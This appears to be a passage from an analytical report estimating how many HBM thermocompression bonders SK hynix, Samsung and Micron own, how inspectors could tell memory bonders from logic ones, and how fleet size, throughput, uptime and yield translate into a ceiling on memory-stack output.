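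SEMES's bonders may be much cheaper still. It sold around 100 billion won of them in 2023 and aimed for more than 250 billion in 2024. If it met that target and sales were even through each year, it sold about 175 billion won of bonders in the year to June 2024. It delivered nearly 100 machines in that period, which would put the price at about 1.75 billion won each, little more than half Hanmi's present price. The machines could be simpler, or the price could be lower because a parent and its subsidiary can set whatever price suits the group. SEMES's 13.1% of the market in 2025 would be about 23 machines at $2 million each but nearly 40 at 1.75 billion won.

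Using a company's total revenue when the HBM figure is unavailable overstates the count. Hanmi's revenue from all products was 494 billion won in the first nine months of 2025, going by the annual and fourth-quarter figures in Digital Today (2026). HBM bonders brought in 366 billion of that, or about 74%. The company also sells electromagnetic shielding equipment and machines that cut and sort finished packages. Dividing the total by 3 billion won per machine would give 165 bonders, about 40 too many.

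The gap is probably growing. 권 (2026) reported in *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주* that Hanmi had sold more than 200 of its cutting machines by October 2026, over twice as many as the year before. Since late 2025 Hanmi has also shipped bonders for 2.5D packaging, which don't stack memory.

Even revenue from HBM bonders may include more than new machines. In 2025, during the dispute in which it withdrew its engineers, Hanmi began charging SK hynix for maintenance that had been free. Makers also earn revenue from upgrading installed machines, which doesn't increase the number of bonders.

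Revenue is also a poor guide to when bonders were sold. Hanmi's sales fell to 50.9 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, 65.5% below a year earlier, partly because customers put off orders while they moved to HBM4. Third-quarter sales were 181 billion won, and Hanmi said it would not record revenue from some deliveries until the fourth. A count based on revenue can therefore be badly wrong for a single quarter, but the error is much smaller over two or three years.

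### What the factories could have made

In 2024 Hanmi planned to raise the capacity of its newest plant, its sixth, from 264 bonders a year to 420 in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders, Eyeing Strong Growth in 2024-26* (2024). The report is ambiguous about whether the other five plants added to the total.

Hanmi's revenue for 2025 was 576.7 billion won, less than half of the 1.2 trillion its chief executive had projected. If three-quarters of the actual revenue came from HBM bonders at 3 billion won each, Hanmi sold about 140, a third of the planned capacity. Even if all of it came from these bonders, the total would be about 190.

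Capacity is still useful as an upper limit because it doesn't depend on the sales that the maker or its customers declare. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the sixth factory could have built about 1,000 machines if Hanmi reached 420 a year on schedule and stayed there. Three-quarters of Hanmi's revenue over the same period matches sales of about 400. An inspector with only the capacity figure could not rule out the other 600, which probably never existed, and would also want the maker's serial numbers and parts purchases. The capacity of the other makers is unclear.

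Spare capacity also lets the fleet grow quickly. Hanmi was raising its output in July 2026 and warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*).

### What company filings leave out

South Korean filings are the firmest evidence behind the order count, but they can omit smaller contracts. A company on the main Seoul exchange must disclose a single supply contract once it reaches 5% of the previous year's sales. 이 (2026) explained in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* that Hanmi's threshold for 2026 was about 28.8 billion won. At 3 billion won a machine, Hanmi can sell a customer nine bonders in one contract without having to disclose it.

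Hanmi made a sale of this kind in 2026, when it began supplying packaging bonders to a Taiwanese contract chipmaker without disclosing the customer's name or the contract's value. The industry estimate was ten or more machines, at a value just under the disclosure floor. Those machines were for processors, but a sale to a memory maker could go undisclosed under the same rule. The rule also doesn't stop a customer from splitting a large purchase into several small contracts.

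Companies can also disclose smaller contracts, and Hanmi often does. It announced the SK hynix order of January 2026, which was only 1.7% of its previous year's sales. An analyst therefore can't assume that every contract below 5% goes unannounced, or that no announcement means no contract. The 5% threshold also rises in won as a company's sales grow. If Hanmi's 2026 sales reach the 785 billion won that one brokerage expected, a contract for 13 machines could go unreported in 2027.

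Other makers report differently. ASMPT chooses which orders to announce and usually does not name the buyer. SEMES sells within the Samsung group, so press figures come from sales targets and industry sources. Some machines never appear as sales, such as the demonstration bonder ASMPT supplied to Micron in 2024. These machines can place dies like any other bonder, although one or two matter little in a fleet of hundreds.

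Makers' delivery records also leave out retirements, since only the owner knows which bonders it has scrapped, sold on or put in storage. An upper-bound count should include every bonder delivered until its owner can prove it is gone.

### A range for the installed base

These figures give a rough range for the number of bonders sold to each of the three leading memory makers by the end of September 2026. For SK hynix, the lower end is roughly 200. It includes 156 machines from Hanmi's contracts since mid-2023, at 3 billion won per machine, plus about 25 from ASMPT and 23 from Hanwha. The upper end starts with the table's 185 and adds 80 for Hanmi's older or unreported sales, 57 for ASMPT and 26 for Hanwha. It also assumes that SK hynix bought the 80 or so machines missing from the expected order of 100, which brings the total to about 430.

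The 50 bonders that The Elec reported at SK hynix in December 2025 are consistent with this, because they were only the machines working on HBM4, and the company was still making large amounts of HBM3E.

Samsung's range is mostly guesswork. The lower end, about 150, consists of the nearly 100 machines SEMES delivered in the year to June 2024, another 23 in 2025 and a small allowance for everything else. If SEMES met its 2024 target and has since sold at its 2025 rate, at 1.75 billion won a machine, it has sold about 290 machines since the start of 2023. Toray and Shinkawa supplied more than SEMES in earlier years, so another 130 is a reasonable allowance, which brings the upper end to 420.

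A low estimate of Micron's purchases is about 100 machines, which is the roughly 70 reported for 2025 plus half as many for 2024, since some in the industry expected orders to double. For a high estimate, an analyst can take three-quarters of Hanmi's revenue since the start of 2024, including a broker's forecast for the second quarter of 2026, subtract the SK hynix contracts and assume that Micron bought everything else. This gives about 270 machines, and Shinkawa's sales might raise it to 300. Some of the 270 went to China, so the real figure is probably well below the high estimate.

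| Owner | Lower | Upper | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 200 | 430 | South Korea |
| Samsung | 150 | 420 | South Korea |
| Micron | 100 | 300 | Mainly Taiwan, with sites in Singapore, Japan and the United States |
| Total | 450 | 1,150 | |

South Korea would then have between 350 and 850 bonders for HBM. We can't tell from orders how Micron divides its machines between countries, because the contracts name the buyer but rarely the plant. Any split between countries will also change as companies build new plants. SK hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028, according to *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 908억원…영업이익률 50% 돌파* (조, 2026).

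Market revenue provides a partial check on the total. If makers had sold 230 HBM bonders a year since the start of 2024, they would have delivered about 630 by September 2026, which is within the range but near its lower end. That figure includes sales to China and excludes bonders sold before 2024. It isn't independent evidence because it assumes the same $2 million price.

At that rate of sale, a year-old count would omit about 230 machines, a fifth of the upper total and half of the lower one.

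## Telling memory bonders from those doing other work

The range of 450 to 1,150 covers only the bonders at the three big memory makers. Processor makers and packaging companies own hundreds more, and a state could use some of those to make HBM. An inspector needs to know what each machine is used for now and how easily its owner could switch it to stacking memory.

### What else the machines make

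Intel is the largest known owner of thermocompression bonders outside the memory industry. Patel put its fleet at nearly 300 in January 2022, far more than its advanced packages needed. Intel also used them on ordinary processors, where a cheaper flip-chip machine and an oven would have done, because it judged that a ruined processor cost more than the slower machine. Patel expected a new packaging plant in Malaysia to double the fleet. According to DIGITIMES, that plant was due to start mass production only in the second half of 2026, so Intel may have between 300 and 600 machines. Intel (2025) still lists thermal compression bonding among its packaging steps. Intel has also begun outsourcing. TrendForce relays a report that it has set up EMIB, its method of joining dies through small silicon bridges, at Amkor's plant in Songdo. That would probably put bonders for logic chips in South Korea,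 where most HBM bonders are.

Packaging companies that work for chipmakers are the fastest-growing group of buyers. ASMPT sells them machines that mount a "compound die", a piece of interposer with its chips already attached, on the package substrate. It announced orders for 19 and then 15 of these machines in 2025, and for more than 50 in July 2026, at least 84 in all. Kulicke & Soffa reported 120 bonders in the field in February 2026 (*KLIC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). It sold them first to an American company that makes its own chips, then to a foundry (a factory that makes chips other firms have designed) and to packaging companies. It does not name the American company. If that company is Intel, Patel's count also includes some of the 120.

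2.5D packaging can use thermocompression bonders to place the processor and finished HBM stacks on the interposer. Bonders used for this step handle HBM but do not produce it.

Stacked DDR5, which is used in servers, is the hardest use to separate from HBM because the same companies make both from thin DRAM dies with TSVs. DKSH names DDR5 alongside HBM as a source of demand for Hanmi's bonders but gives no quantities. The ranges for SK hynix, Samsung and Micron probably already include any bonders used for stacked DDR5, which would make those ranges too high for HBM alone.

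Patel also lists phone chips that Samsung, Qualcomm and Huawei packaged with thermocompression. A Kulicke & Soffa announcement on I-Connect007 adds co-packaged optics, which puts optical links inside the processor package. Kulicke & Soffa expects bonders to assemble high-bandwidth flash, a stack of storage chips built to match HBM's speed, but not before 2027.

| Use | Bonders | Basis |
|---|---|---|
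| HBM at the three leading makers | 450–1,150 | Orders and revenue; may include stacked DDR5 |
| Intel's processors | 300–600 | Patel's count and Intel's expansion plan, both from 2022 |
| AI processors at packaging companies | at least 84 | ASMPT's orders, some not yet delivered |
| Other logic | up to 120 | Kulicke & Soffa's total; may overlap with Intel's |
| 2.5D packaging on Hanmi machines | 10 or more | Industry estimate of one sale |
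| Phones, optics, high-bandwidth flash | unknown, probably few | |

Logic therefore occupies roughly 400 to 800 machines. Sales figures also suggest that many bonders do work other than HBM. ASMPT (2026) valued the market for thermocompression bonders at about $760 million in 2025. TechInsights' figures for HBM bonders, extended from nine months to twelve, come to about $464 million, which leaves nearly $300 million, or 39%, for everything else. That would buy about 150 machines at $2 million each, or 240 at the $1.25 million Patel gave in 2022. The two firms may define the market differently, so the 39% is only a rough guide.

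### Hanmi now sells to both sides

Until recently, a Hanmi bonder was a fairly reliable sign of memory work. But in March 2026, at a trade fair in Shanghai, Hanmi showed two bonders for 2.5D packaging. The 2.5D TC Bonder 40 bonds chips up to 40 by 40 millimetres to wafers, and the 2.5D TC Bonder 120 handles larger interposers, on a wafer or a substrate. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that Chinese and Taiwanese foundries had asked for them.

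The Taiwanese foundry that bought ten or more Hanmi machines put them into production to package AI processors. 이 says this was the first South Korean 2.5D machine to pass a Taiwanese foundry's production qualification. He adds that customers now want such different die and substrate sizes that one model can't serve them all, so more variants are likely.

Hanmi's name on a machine is therefore weaker evidence than it was that the machine bonds HBM. Hanmi also sells machines that a hurried inspector could mistake for HBM bonders. *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* (Wang, 2026) describes a flip-chip machine for AI processors, and Asia Today mentions a "BOC COB" bonder that Hanmi has begun supplying to a memory maker. The confusion matters most at a packaging company that does both HBM and other bonding. SJSemi, which packages the HBM for Huawei's supply chain, could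 have HBM bonders in one room and 2.5D bonders in the next.

### What separates the two kinds

An HBM bonder must pick up a die about a centimetre across and, in taller stacks, about 30 micrometres thick, and place it precisely on a wafer. Logic work usually involves larger, thicker dies and more force, and often a substrate instead of a wafer. The published specifications overlap a good deal. The table draws on two Besi data sheets, *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* and *9800 TC next*; a Semiconductor Directory trade listing, *APAMA PLUS-W*; and the 2016 specification in *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*.

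| Machine | Places dies on | Die or head size | Thinnest die | Force, newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besi Datacon 8800 TC advanced | Wafer or substrate | 2–16 mm dies | 50 µm, thinner on request | 3–250 |
| Kulicke & Soffa APAMA Plus-W | Wafer | 1–20 mm dies | 75 µm | 3–300 |
| Kulicke & Soffa substrate bonder, 2016 | Substrate | 38 mm head | 30 µm | 0.5–500 |
| Besi 9800 TC next | Wafer or panel | 35 mm heater | "Thin dies", no figure | up to 500, or 1,000 as an option |

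An inspector can't use die size to rule out memory work on a large logic bonder, because a head built for 38-millimetre dies can press a one-centimetre memory die if someone fits the right tool. Die size can rule out large processors on a smaller machine, since one built for 16-millimetre dies can't bond them.

Thin-die handling is a better clue. A machine needs special parts to push a die 30 micrometres thick off the tape and carry it. Two of the four machines can't handle dies that thin in their standard form. But Besi offers handling for thinner dies on request, and the Kulicke & Soffa substrate machine, which customers would mostly have bought for logic, had thin-die handling in 2016.

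A bonder's stage, which holds whatever the dies are placed on, does not clearly show whether the machine is used for HBM. Memory makers stack HBM on wafers, but a determined producer might use a substrate machine to stack it on base dies already cut from the wafer. Kulicke & Soffa sold its substrate model for "stacked die" too, and makers of the Hybrid Memory Cube, an early rival to HBM, stacked their product on package substrates with machines of this type. A wafer stage is also weak evidence by itself, because 2.5D packaging places dies on wafers too. In 2016 Kulicke & Soffa offered one wafer model for both HBM and interposer assembly.

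Software is the least useful feature for telling memory bonders from those doing other work. The Besi 8800 has one mode for stacked dies and another for dies placed side by side, and operators can set a separate heating profile for each layer of a stack. Besi advertises that recipes can be transferred between machines. A producer with a working HBM recipe could copy it in minutes to a machine of the same model used for logic, though it would still have to tune the recipe.

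### Converting one into the other

To turn a substrate bonder that mounts processors into one that stacks HBM, an owner would need:

- a stage and loader for 300-millimetre wafers
- a bond tool the size of the memory die
- ejector and pick-up parts for very thin dies
- equipment for flux, film or plasma, whichever the process uses
- a recipe for every layer, and good test stacks to prove it.

Some bonders can handle both substrates and wafers. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* describes a bonder that is "field configurable" for strips, separate substrates or wafers, which suggests the change takes place in the customer's plant. ASMPT offers the same platform to HBM makers. The Besi 8800 accepts both wafers and substrates, and operators change its bond tools by hand. Kulicke & Soffa sells separate wafer and substrate models but says they share a platform and a bond-head design.

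None of these makers' descriptions gives a duration or a price for the change, or describes a customer moving a logic bonder to HBM. If the parts are already on site, a reasonable guess is that the mechanical work takes a few days to a few weeks.

Qualification, in which the customer proves that a machine makes good product reliably, takes much longer. Kulicke & Soffa shipped its first HBM machine to a large memory maker in the last quarter of 2025. The machine was still in qualification in May 2026, according to Statementdog's earnings call transcript, *庫力索法 (KLIC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The company expected volume production in its 2027 financial year, which began around October 2026, at least nine months after shipment.

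That case overstates how long a state in a hurry would need, so an inspector shouldn't treat nine months as the time a conversion takes. Kulicke & Soffa was a new supplier that had to meet a commercial customer's standards. A memory maker that already runs the same model could skip much of the work, and a government that urgently wanted stacks could accept losses that a business would not.

The need for the makers' engineers may be a stronger obstacle. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production* reports that Hanmi formed a team of more than 50 specialists to maintain and tune a single model. SK hynix's dependence on Hanmi's staff in 2025 shows how valuable such help is. An agreement could require makers to report every conversion kit, thin-die part and service visit, but this would miss owners who make their own tooling.

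Machines left out of the count can also be converted to thermocompression. DirectIndustry's *NEW* includes Kulicke & Soffa's description of a modular design that owners can upgrade from high-accuracy flip-chip work to thermocompression. ASMPT's *AFC Plus* describes one of the company's die bonders that "can be classified" as thermocompression in many cases. A count based on product names would miss both.

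### Finding out what a machine is doing

The inspector has four checks, and the later ones catch what the earlier ones miss.

1. **Model and fittings.** The inspector compares the serial number with the maker's record of how it configured the machine, then looks at what is fitted now: the stage, the loader, the bond tool, the ejector parts and any flux or film unit. A one-centimetre tool on a 2.5D bonder may be innocent, because such a machine also places finished HBM stacks of about that size. Parts for 30-micrometre dies are not, because a finished stack is many times thicker. The inspector should also look in the tool cupboard, since an owner can swap a bond tool by hand before a visit.

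2. **What feeds the machine.** The Besi 8800 holds up to 25 wafers in a cassette and can switch between them automatically, so one visible wafer is not enough. Thin DRAM dies with TSVs going onto a base wafer mean HBM or something close to it. To rule out DDR5, the inspector needs the die's design or a look at its bumps. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, whereas an ordinary DRAM chip has at most sixteen.

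3. **The production log.** A stack leaves a clear pattern, because the machine returns to the same position a dozen times at slightly greater heights, often with a different heating profile each time. Processor work shows one or a few placements at each position. The Besi 8800 can export its process data through SECS/GEM, the industry's standard link between machines and factory computers, but tracking of individual dies and wafer maps are options that the owner may not have bought. The owner also controls the computer, so the inspector needs a copy of the log from the factory system, ideally one made continuously.

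4. **Wafers and shipments.** The plant's purchases and sales should account for every placement in the log. DRAM wafers arriving at a company that only packages processors need an explanation, since such a company should receive its HBM as finished stacks.

Suppose a logic line's log shows 600,000 placements in a month, and the plant shipped 100,000 packages with four bonded dies each. Those packages account for 400,000 placements. The other 200,000 could be test runs, scrap or about 16,700 HBM stacks of 12 dies each, enough for about 2,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The inspector would then ask for the scrap and the wafers it came from. A state could shrink the gap by overstating its processor shipments, so a customer's receipts are better evidence than the plant's own invoices.

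The checks work less well for stacked DDR5 in a memory plant, where the machine, the fittings and much of the log would look the same as for HBM. If an owner can't show that stacked DDR5 left the building, the inspector should count the machine as an HBM bonder.

### Counting 100 machines or 60

In a hypothetical state with 100 bonders, owners declare 40 for logic, close to the 39% estimated from the sales figures. If every machine set 1,000 dies an hour, all year, and made only good 12-high stacks, each could make 730,000 stacks a year.

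| | All 100 counted | Only 60 counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, stacks a year | 73.0 million | 43.8 million |
| Most the state could hide if it declares 40 million | 33.0 million | 3.8 million |
| Accelerators from the hidden stacks, at eight each | 4.1 million | 475,000 |

Both ceilings are proportional to the hourly rate. An inspector who used the higher one could miss several million accelerators, so the lower one is very tempting.

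Counting only 60 is right for a past period in which inspectors know that the other 40 did no HBM work. To know this, they need access to the machines, logs that match the wafers and shipments, and either continuous monitoring or visits too frequent for the owners to convert a bonder between them. Counting all 100 is right when inspectors lack any one of these. It is also right for questions about the future, such as how much HBM the state could make in the year after leaving the agreement, because past logs don't limit what the owners do next. Converting the 40 would take some weeks, but it is safer to ignore that delay.

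Between the two, inspectors who visit the logic machines at fixed intervals, but don't trust the logs, can count a fraction of the 40:

machines counted = 60 + 40 × (T − c) ÷ T

Here T is the number of days between visits and c is the number of days needed to convert a machine and convert it back. When c is greater than T, the logic machines add nothing to the count. With visits every 90 days and a 30-day round trip, the inspector counts about 87 machines, which gives a ceiling of 63 million stacks. With monthly visits, the count falls to 60.

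The formula's accuracy depends on c, and nobody has published a value for it. If a round-trip conversion takes ten days, quarterly visits lower the count only to about 96 machines, which hardly justifies the travel. Until someone times a real conversion, inspectors on a quarterly schedule should count nearly all the machines. Visiting at random dates, or putting seals on the stage and the tool holder, would improve the estimate more than a better guess at c.

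For some states, counting every bonder gives a ceiling too high to be useful. If 200 of Intel's machines are in the United States, counting them at the same rate would add 146 million stacks a year to the American ceiling, although Micron makes most of its HBM in Taiwan. For the United States, the inspector would get a tighter limit from the number of DRAM wafers with TSVs that American plants can produce.

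## Converting a fleet into a ceiling on memory stacks

The 73 million stacks a year for 100 bonders came from machines that never stop and never spoil a stack. The full formula has a term for each of those assumptions:

stacks per year = bonders × throughput × 8,760 × uptime ÷ layers × (yield per bond)^layers

The last term is the yield raised to the power of the number of layers. An inspector uses different values for the terms when calculating a ceiling than when calculating an estimate.

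| Term | Meaning | For a ceiling | For an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonders | Machines that can stack HBM | Every machine whose owner cannot prove it did other work | Machines known to stack HBM |
| Throughput | Placements per bonder per hour of running time, all heads together | The fastest rate in any process the machine can run | The rate in the plant's logs |
| 8,760 | Hours in a year | 8,760 | 8,760 |
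| Uptime | Share of those hours in which the bonder is producing | 100% | 75% in the example below, which is an assumption |
| Layers | Dies that the bonders place on each stack | The shortest stack worth building | The height of the actual product |
| Yield per bond | Chance that a placement does not spoil the stack | 100% | 99% in the example below |

A bonder that arrives during the year counts only for the part of the year that remains. According to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*, Hanmi was to deliver the bonders in SK hynix's June 2026 order by early September. A bonder that started on 5 September had about 2,800 hours left in the year, so it counts as about a third of a machine for 2026.

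The divisor for a fleet's die placements equals the stack height only if thermocompression bonders place every die. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that memory makers are discussing hybrid bonding for only some of the layers. If hybrid bonders placed eight dies of a 16-high stack, the divisor would fall from sixteen to eight, and the same thermocompression fleet could finish twice as many stacks.

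Throughput should be multiplied by uptime only if it was calculated over the hours the bonders were running. If a plant divides a month's placements by all the hours in the month, the result already accounts for stoppages, and multiplying it by uptime would count them twice.

### The formula applied to 100 bonders

Suppose 100 bonders each place 500 dies an hour, run 75% of the time and make 12-high stacks, and 99% of bonds are good.

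1. The fleet makes 100 × 500 × 8,760 × 0.75 = 328.5 million placements a year.
2. At twelve placements each, that is 27.4 million stacks.
3. The share of stacks with twelve good bonds is 0.99^12, or 88.6%, which leaves 24.3 million good stacks.

At 1,000 placements an hour the answer doubles to 48.5 million. With eight stacks each, these would supply between 3 and 6 million accelerators.

NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin processors use eight stacks each, and other designs use fewer. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four stacks, probably 8-high, so each processor would need 32 placements, compared with 96 for Rubin. At 1,000 placements an hour, the 100 bonders could make 75.8 million 8-high stacks, enough for 19 million accelerators. But the 950DT has only about half the arithmetic performance of NVIDIA's 2022 H100, so 19 million of them are worth far less than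 19 million Rubins.

Measuring output in gigabits instead of stacks removes most of this ambiguity. Each placement adds one die, so a fleet's output in gigabits is the number of placements times the capacity of each die, minus losses. With 24-gigabit dies, the 100 bonders make 14.0 billion gigabits a year as 12-high stacks and 14.5 billion as 8-high stacks. Switching from 12-high to 8-high raises the number of stacks by 56% but the amount of memory by only 4%. An agreement that set its limit in gigabits would give a state little reason to change its stack height, though inspectors would have to know the capacity of the dies.

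### Stack yield

The yield term is the rule behind the 92% that Patel and colleagues give for 8-high stacks. At 99% per bond it leaves nearly 89% of 12-high ones. (They print 87%, slightly less than their own rule gives.)

The rule is too simple for tall stacks, where small defects add up. If each of the first eight bonds succeeds 99% of the time and each of the last four only 97%, the yield of a 12-high stack is 82%, compared with 89% if all twelve succeed 99% of the time.

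The formula leaves out dies that the DRAM plant spoils. Patel and colleagues think memory makers lose more at that stage than in stacking. A bad die that the plant discards before bonding takes no bonder time, but an undetected one ruins a whole stack, so the yield per bond has to account for undetected bad dies.

What counts as a good stack also depends on the buyer. The HBM4 standard asks for 8 gigabits a second on each data line, and NVIDIA asked its suppliers for as much as 11.7. ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다...양사 도합 300억Gb 달할 듯* (2026) reports that SK hynix had trouble reaching the top speed in packaging tests, mainly because too little power reached the top dies. NVIDIA also buys parts that run at around 10 gigabits a second, so SK hynix could still sell the slower stacks. A state that builds memory for its own accelerators can set its own standard, so a line with poor yield by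 NVIDIA's measure may have a good yield by the state's. To calculate a ceiling, the inspector should therefore assume a yield of 100%.

### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the faster version of the example, with 48.5 million stacks, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Stacks a year, millions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, placements an hour | 500 to 3,500 | 24 to 170 | 7.0 |
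| Bonders | 56 to 144 | 27 to 70 | 2.6 |
| Layers | 16 to 8 | 35 to 76 | 2.2 |
| Uptime | 50% to 100% | 32 to 65 | 2.0 |
| Yield per bond | 95% to 100% | 30 to 55 | 1.9 |

The throughput range runs from the bottom of Patel's 2022 figures to Kulicke & Soffa's "sprint" rate. The bonder count varies by 44% either way, the same proportion as the estimate of 450 to 1,150 for the three big memory makers. A register of bonders would remove almost all of that uncertainty. The ranges for uptime and yield are generous guesses. At a yield of 95% per bond, a producer throws away nearly half of its 12-high stacks.

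Yield per bond comes last even though the result is most sensitive to it. A fall from 99% to 98% reduces the number of stacks by 11%, whereas losing 1% of the bonders reduces it by 1%. But a yield of 99% is already near the limit of 100%, and uptime cannot exceed 100% either. Raising both to 100% would increase the example's output from 48.5 million stacks to 73 million, a factor of 1.5.

Throughput has no such limit, and no maker publishes a top speed for a current HBM bonder, so throughput accounts for most of the looseness in a ceiling.

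### What bonders produce in practice

The method can be tested on SK hynix and Samsung, because analysts estimate both their output and the size of their bonder fleets. In March 2026 ZDNet Korea, citing the industry, put their combined HBM shipments for the year at about 30 billion gigabits. SK hynix's share was about 20 billion, up from 12 billion in 2025, and Samsung's was about 11 billion, up from roughly 4 billion. At 24 gigabits a die, 30 billion gigabits is 1.25 billion dies, and a bonder places each die once.

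The fleet estimates for the two companies add up to between 350 and 850 machines. Dividing the number of dies by the number of machines and by 8,760 hours gives the average hourly rate per machine over the year, including stoppages. Dividing that by 75% gives the rate per running hour, which can be compared with the published figures.

| | Expected shipments in 2026, billion gigabits | Dies, millions | Bonders | Dies per bonder per hour of the year | Per running hour, at 75% uptime |
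|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 20 | 833 | 200–430 | 221–476 | 295–634 |
| Samsung | 11 | 458 | 150–420 | 125–349 | 166–465 |
| Both | about 30 | 1,250 | 350–850 | 168–408 | 224–544 |

Most published rates are higher, and Kulicke & Soffa's two film demonstrations both exceeded 1,200 dies an hour. SK hynix's latest ASMPT machines have two heads each, according to TrendForce. If two heads per machine is typical, each head runs for 13 to 32 seconds per shipped die, compared with 5.8 seconds in the slower demonstration.

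Some of the gap comes from the method. Shipments leave out dies in failed stacks, and at a 99% yield per bond the true number of placements is 13% higher. Older products with 16-gigabit dies need more placements for the same memory, though they would raise the total by only 5% if they made up a tenth of shipments. The fleet estimate is for the end of September, so it includes machines that arrived during 2026 and did not work the whole year. Each correction raises the rate, but together they still don't bring the middle of the range up to 1,000.

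The output figure for SK hynix is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, reports that the brokerage KB Securities expects Samsung to ship 11.2 billion gigabits in 2026 and to reach 35% of the HBM market. If that share is of gigabits, the whole market is 32 billion, which leaves only 0.8 billion for Micron after SK hynix's 20 billion. Either the share is of revenue or one of the forecasts is wrong. A lower figure for SK hynix would widen the gap with the published rates.

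The check on SK hynix is firmer for 2025 because it relies on machines ordered well before that year. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, HBM TC Bonder SK Hynix Cumulative Orders 358.7 Billion Won* covers orders from mid-2023 to June 2024, which would amount to about 150 bonders at 2.4 billion won each. SK hynix shipped about 500 million dies in 2025, so if those 150 machines had done all the work, each would have averaged 380 dies an hour around the clock. The company also had other bonders, so the real average was lower. Even if the machines cost 3 billion won each, which would mean there were about 120 of them, the average could not have exceeded about 480.

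### Why the machines fall short of their rated speed

An industry source told ZDNet Korea that the total supply of HBM in 2026 was far below demand, so the two companies could expect to sell whatever they made. The article suggests that wafers limited Samsung's output. Samsung could have capacity for about 130,000 wafers a month of its newest DRAM by the end of the year, but most of it was already set aside for HBM and more would be hard to find. When wafers are that short, a company's bonders have to wait for dies.

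Other machines may sit idle because nobody has qualified them for the current product. Those in use may run slowly, since rushing 30-micrometre dies risks more on a production line than in a demonstration. We can't tell slow running from idleness using only total output and machine counts. If the bonders place 1,000 dies an hour when they run, the average machine ran for 17% to 41% of the year.

The observed rate comes from real factories and gives a far smaller number than the published one, so an inspector may be tempted to use it instead.

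| Assumption for 100 bonders making 12-high stacks | Stacks a year, millions |
|---|---|
| Average output of SK hynix's and Samsung's machines, 168 to 408 good dies an hour | 12–30 |
| 500 to 1,000 placements an hour, 75% uptime, 99% yield per bond | 24–49 |
| 1,000 an hour, no stoppages, no losses | 73 |
| 3,500 an hour, no stoppages, no losses | 256 |

Suppose the inspector takes the top of the observed range and tells the parties to an agreement that the state can make no more than 30 million stacks. If the state has enough wafers and runs its bonders at 1,000 bonds an hour for three-quarters of the year, it makes 48.5 million without any hidden machines. The inspector's ceiling is too low by nearly 19 million stacks, enough for 2.3 million accelerators.

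Samsung shows how quickly output per machine can change. Its shipments should rise from about 4 billion gigabits in 2025 to 11 billion in 2026, while its main supplier, SEMES, sold an estimated 23 to 40 HBM bonders in 2025. If Samsung had 150 machines in 2025 and 190 in 2026, average output per machine would rise from 127 dies an hour to 275. The increase would be larger if Samsung started with more machines, because adding 40 would expand the fleet by a smaller percentage. Bonders bought from other makers could explain some of the increase, as could stacks that Samsung made in 2025 and sold later. Even so, a factor based on Samsung's 2025 output would probably be only about half the actual figure within a year.

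The rate of 3,500 an hour, by contrast, sets the ceiling too high. At that rate, the two Korean companies' 350 to 850 bonders would make 11 to 26 billion placements a year, 9 to 21 times what the companies are expected to ship. A bonder might also be able to go faster. Patel gave 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour for flip-chip machines, which place dies and leave all the heating to an oven, and a bonder used the same way might get further into that range. But it would still need to handle thin dies carefully and place them to within a micrometre or two, which takes time, so 3,500 is a reasonable upper rate for a two-head machine.

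The inspector can tighten the ceiling only by finding the real top speed of the models in the fleet. That speed can come from the maker's acceptance test or from a timed run in the customer's factory, using thin dies and the fastest recipe the machine can sustain. In a timed run, however, a customer who wants a low figure has a strong incentive to run the machine slowly. If such tests showed that no machine in a fleet of 100 could exceed 1,500 bonds an hour, the ceiling would fall from 256 million stacks to about 110 million.

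### The limit set by TSV capacity

Memory makers quote their TSV capacity in wafers a month, and it sets a second ceiling. A plant skips the via steps for the wafers that supply top dies, as Patel and colleagues note, so a 12-high stack takes only eleven dies from TSV wafers:

stacks per year = TSV wafers per year × dies per wafer ÷ (layers − 1)

The number of dies on a wafer follows from the size of a die. SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, at which density a 24-gigabit die would cover 150 square millimetres. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is

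dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where the last part removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer gives 471 − 54 = 417 dies.

Lee puts Samsung's HBM output at 170,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026, rising to 250,000 by the end of the year. The table compares the limits on memory stacks calculated from these figures with those calculated from Samsung's bonders.

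| Basis for Samsung | 12-high stacks a year, millions |
|---|---|
| Expected shipments in 2026, 11 billion gigabits | 38 |
| 170,000 TSV wafers a month, every die good | 77 |
| 250,000 TSV wafers a month, every die good | 114 |
| 150 to 420 bonders at 1,000 an hour, no stoppages | 110–307 |
| 150 to 420 bonders at 3,500 an hour, no stoppages | 383–1,073 |

The wafer limit is lower than the bonder limit in nearly every comparison. At 3,500 placements an hour per machine, even the smallest fleet could stack more than three times as many dies as Samsung's wafers supply. The two limits meet only if Samsung has close to 150 machines and each makes no more than 1,000 placements an hour.

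The wafer limit is too low to serve as a ceiling because it uses an outdated density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. Samsung's HBM4 uses a newer DRAM process that packs more memory into the same area. At an illustrative 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, a wafer would hold 528 dies, and the two wafer rows would rise to 98 and 144 million stacks. An inspector needs the actual die size, which is easy to measure on a finished part.

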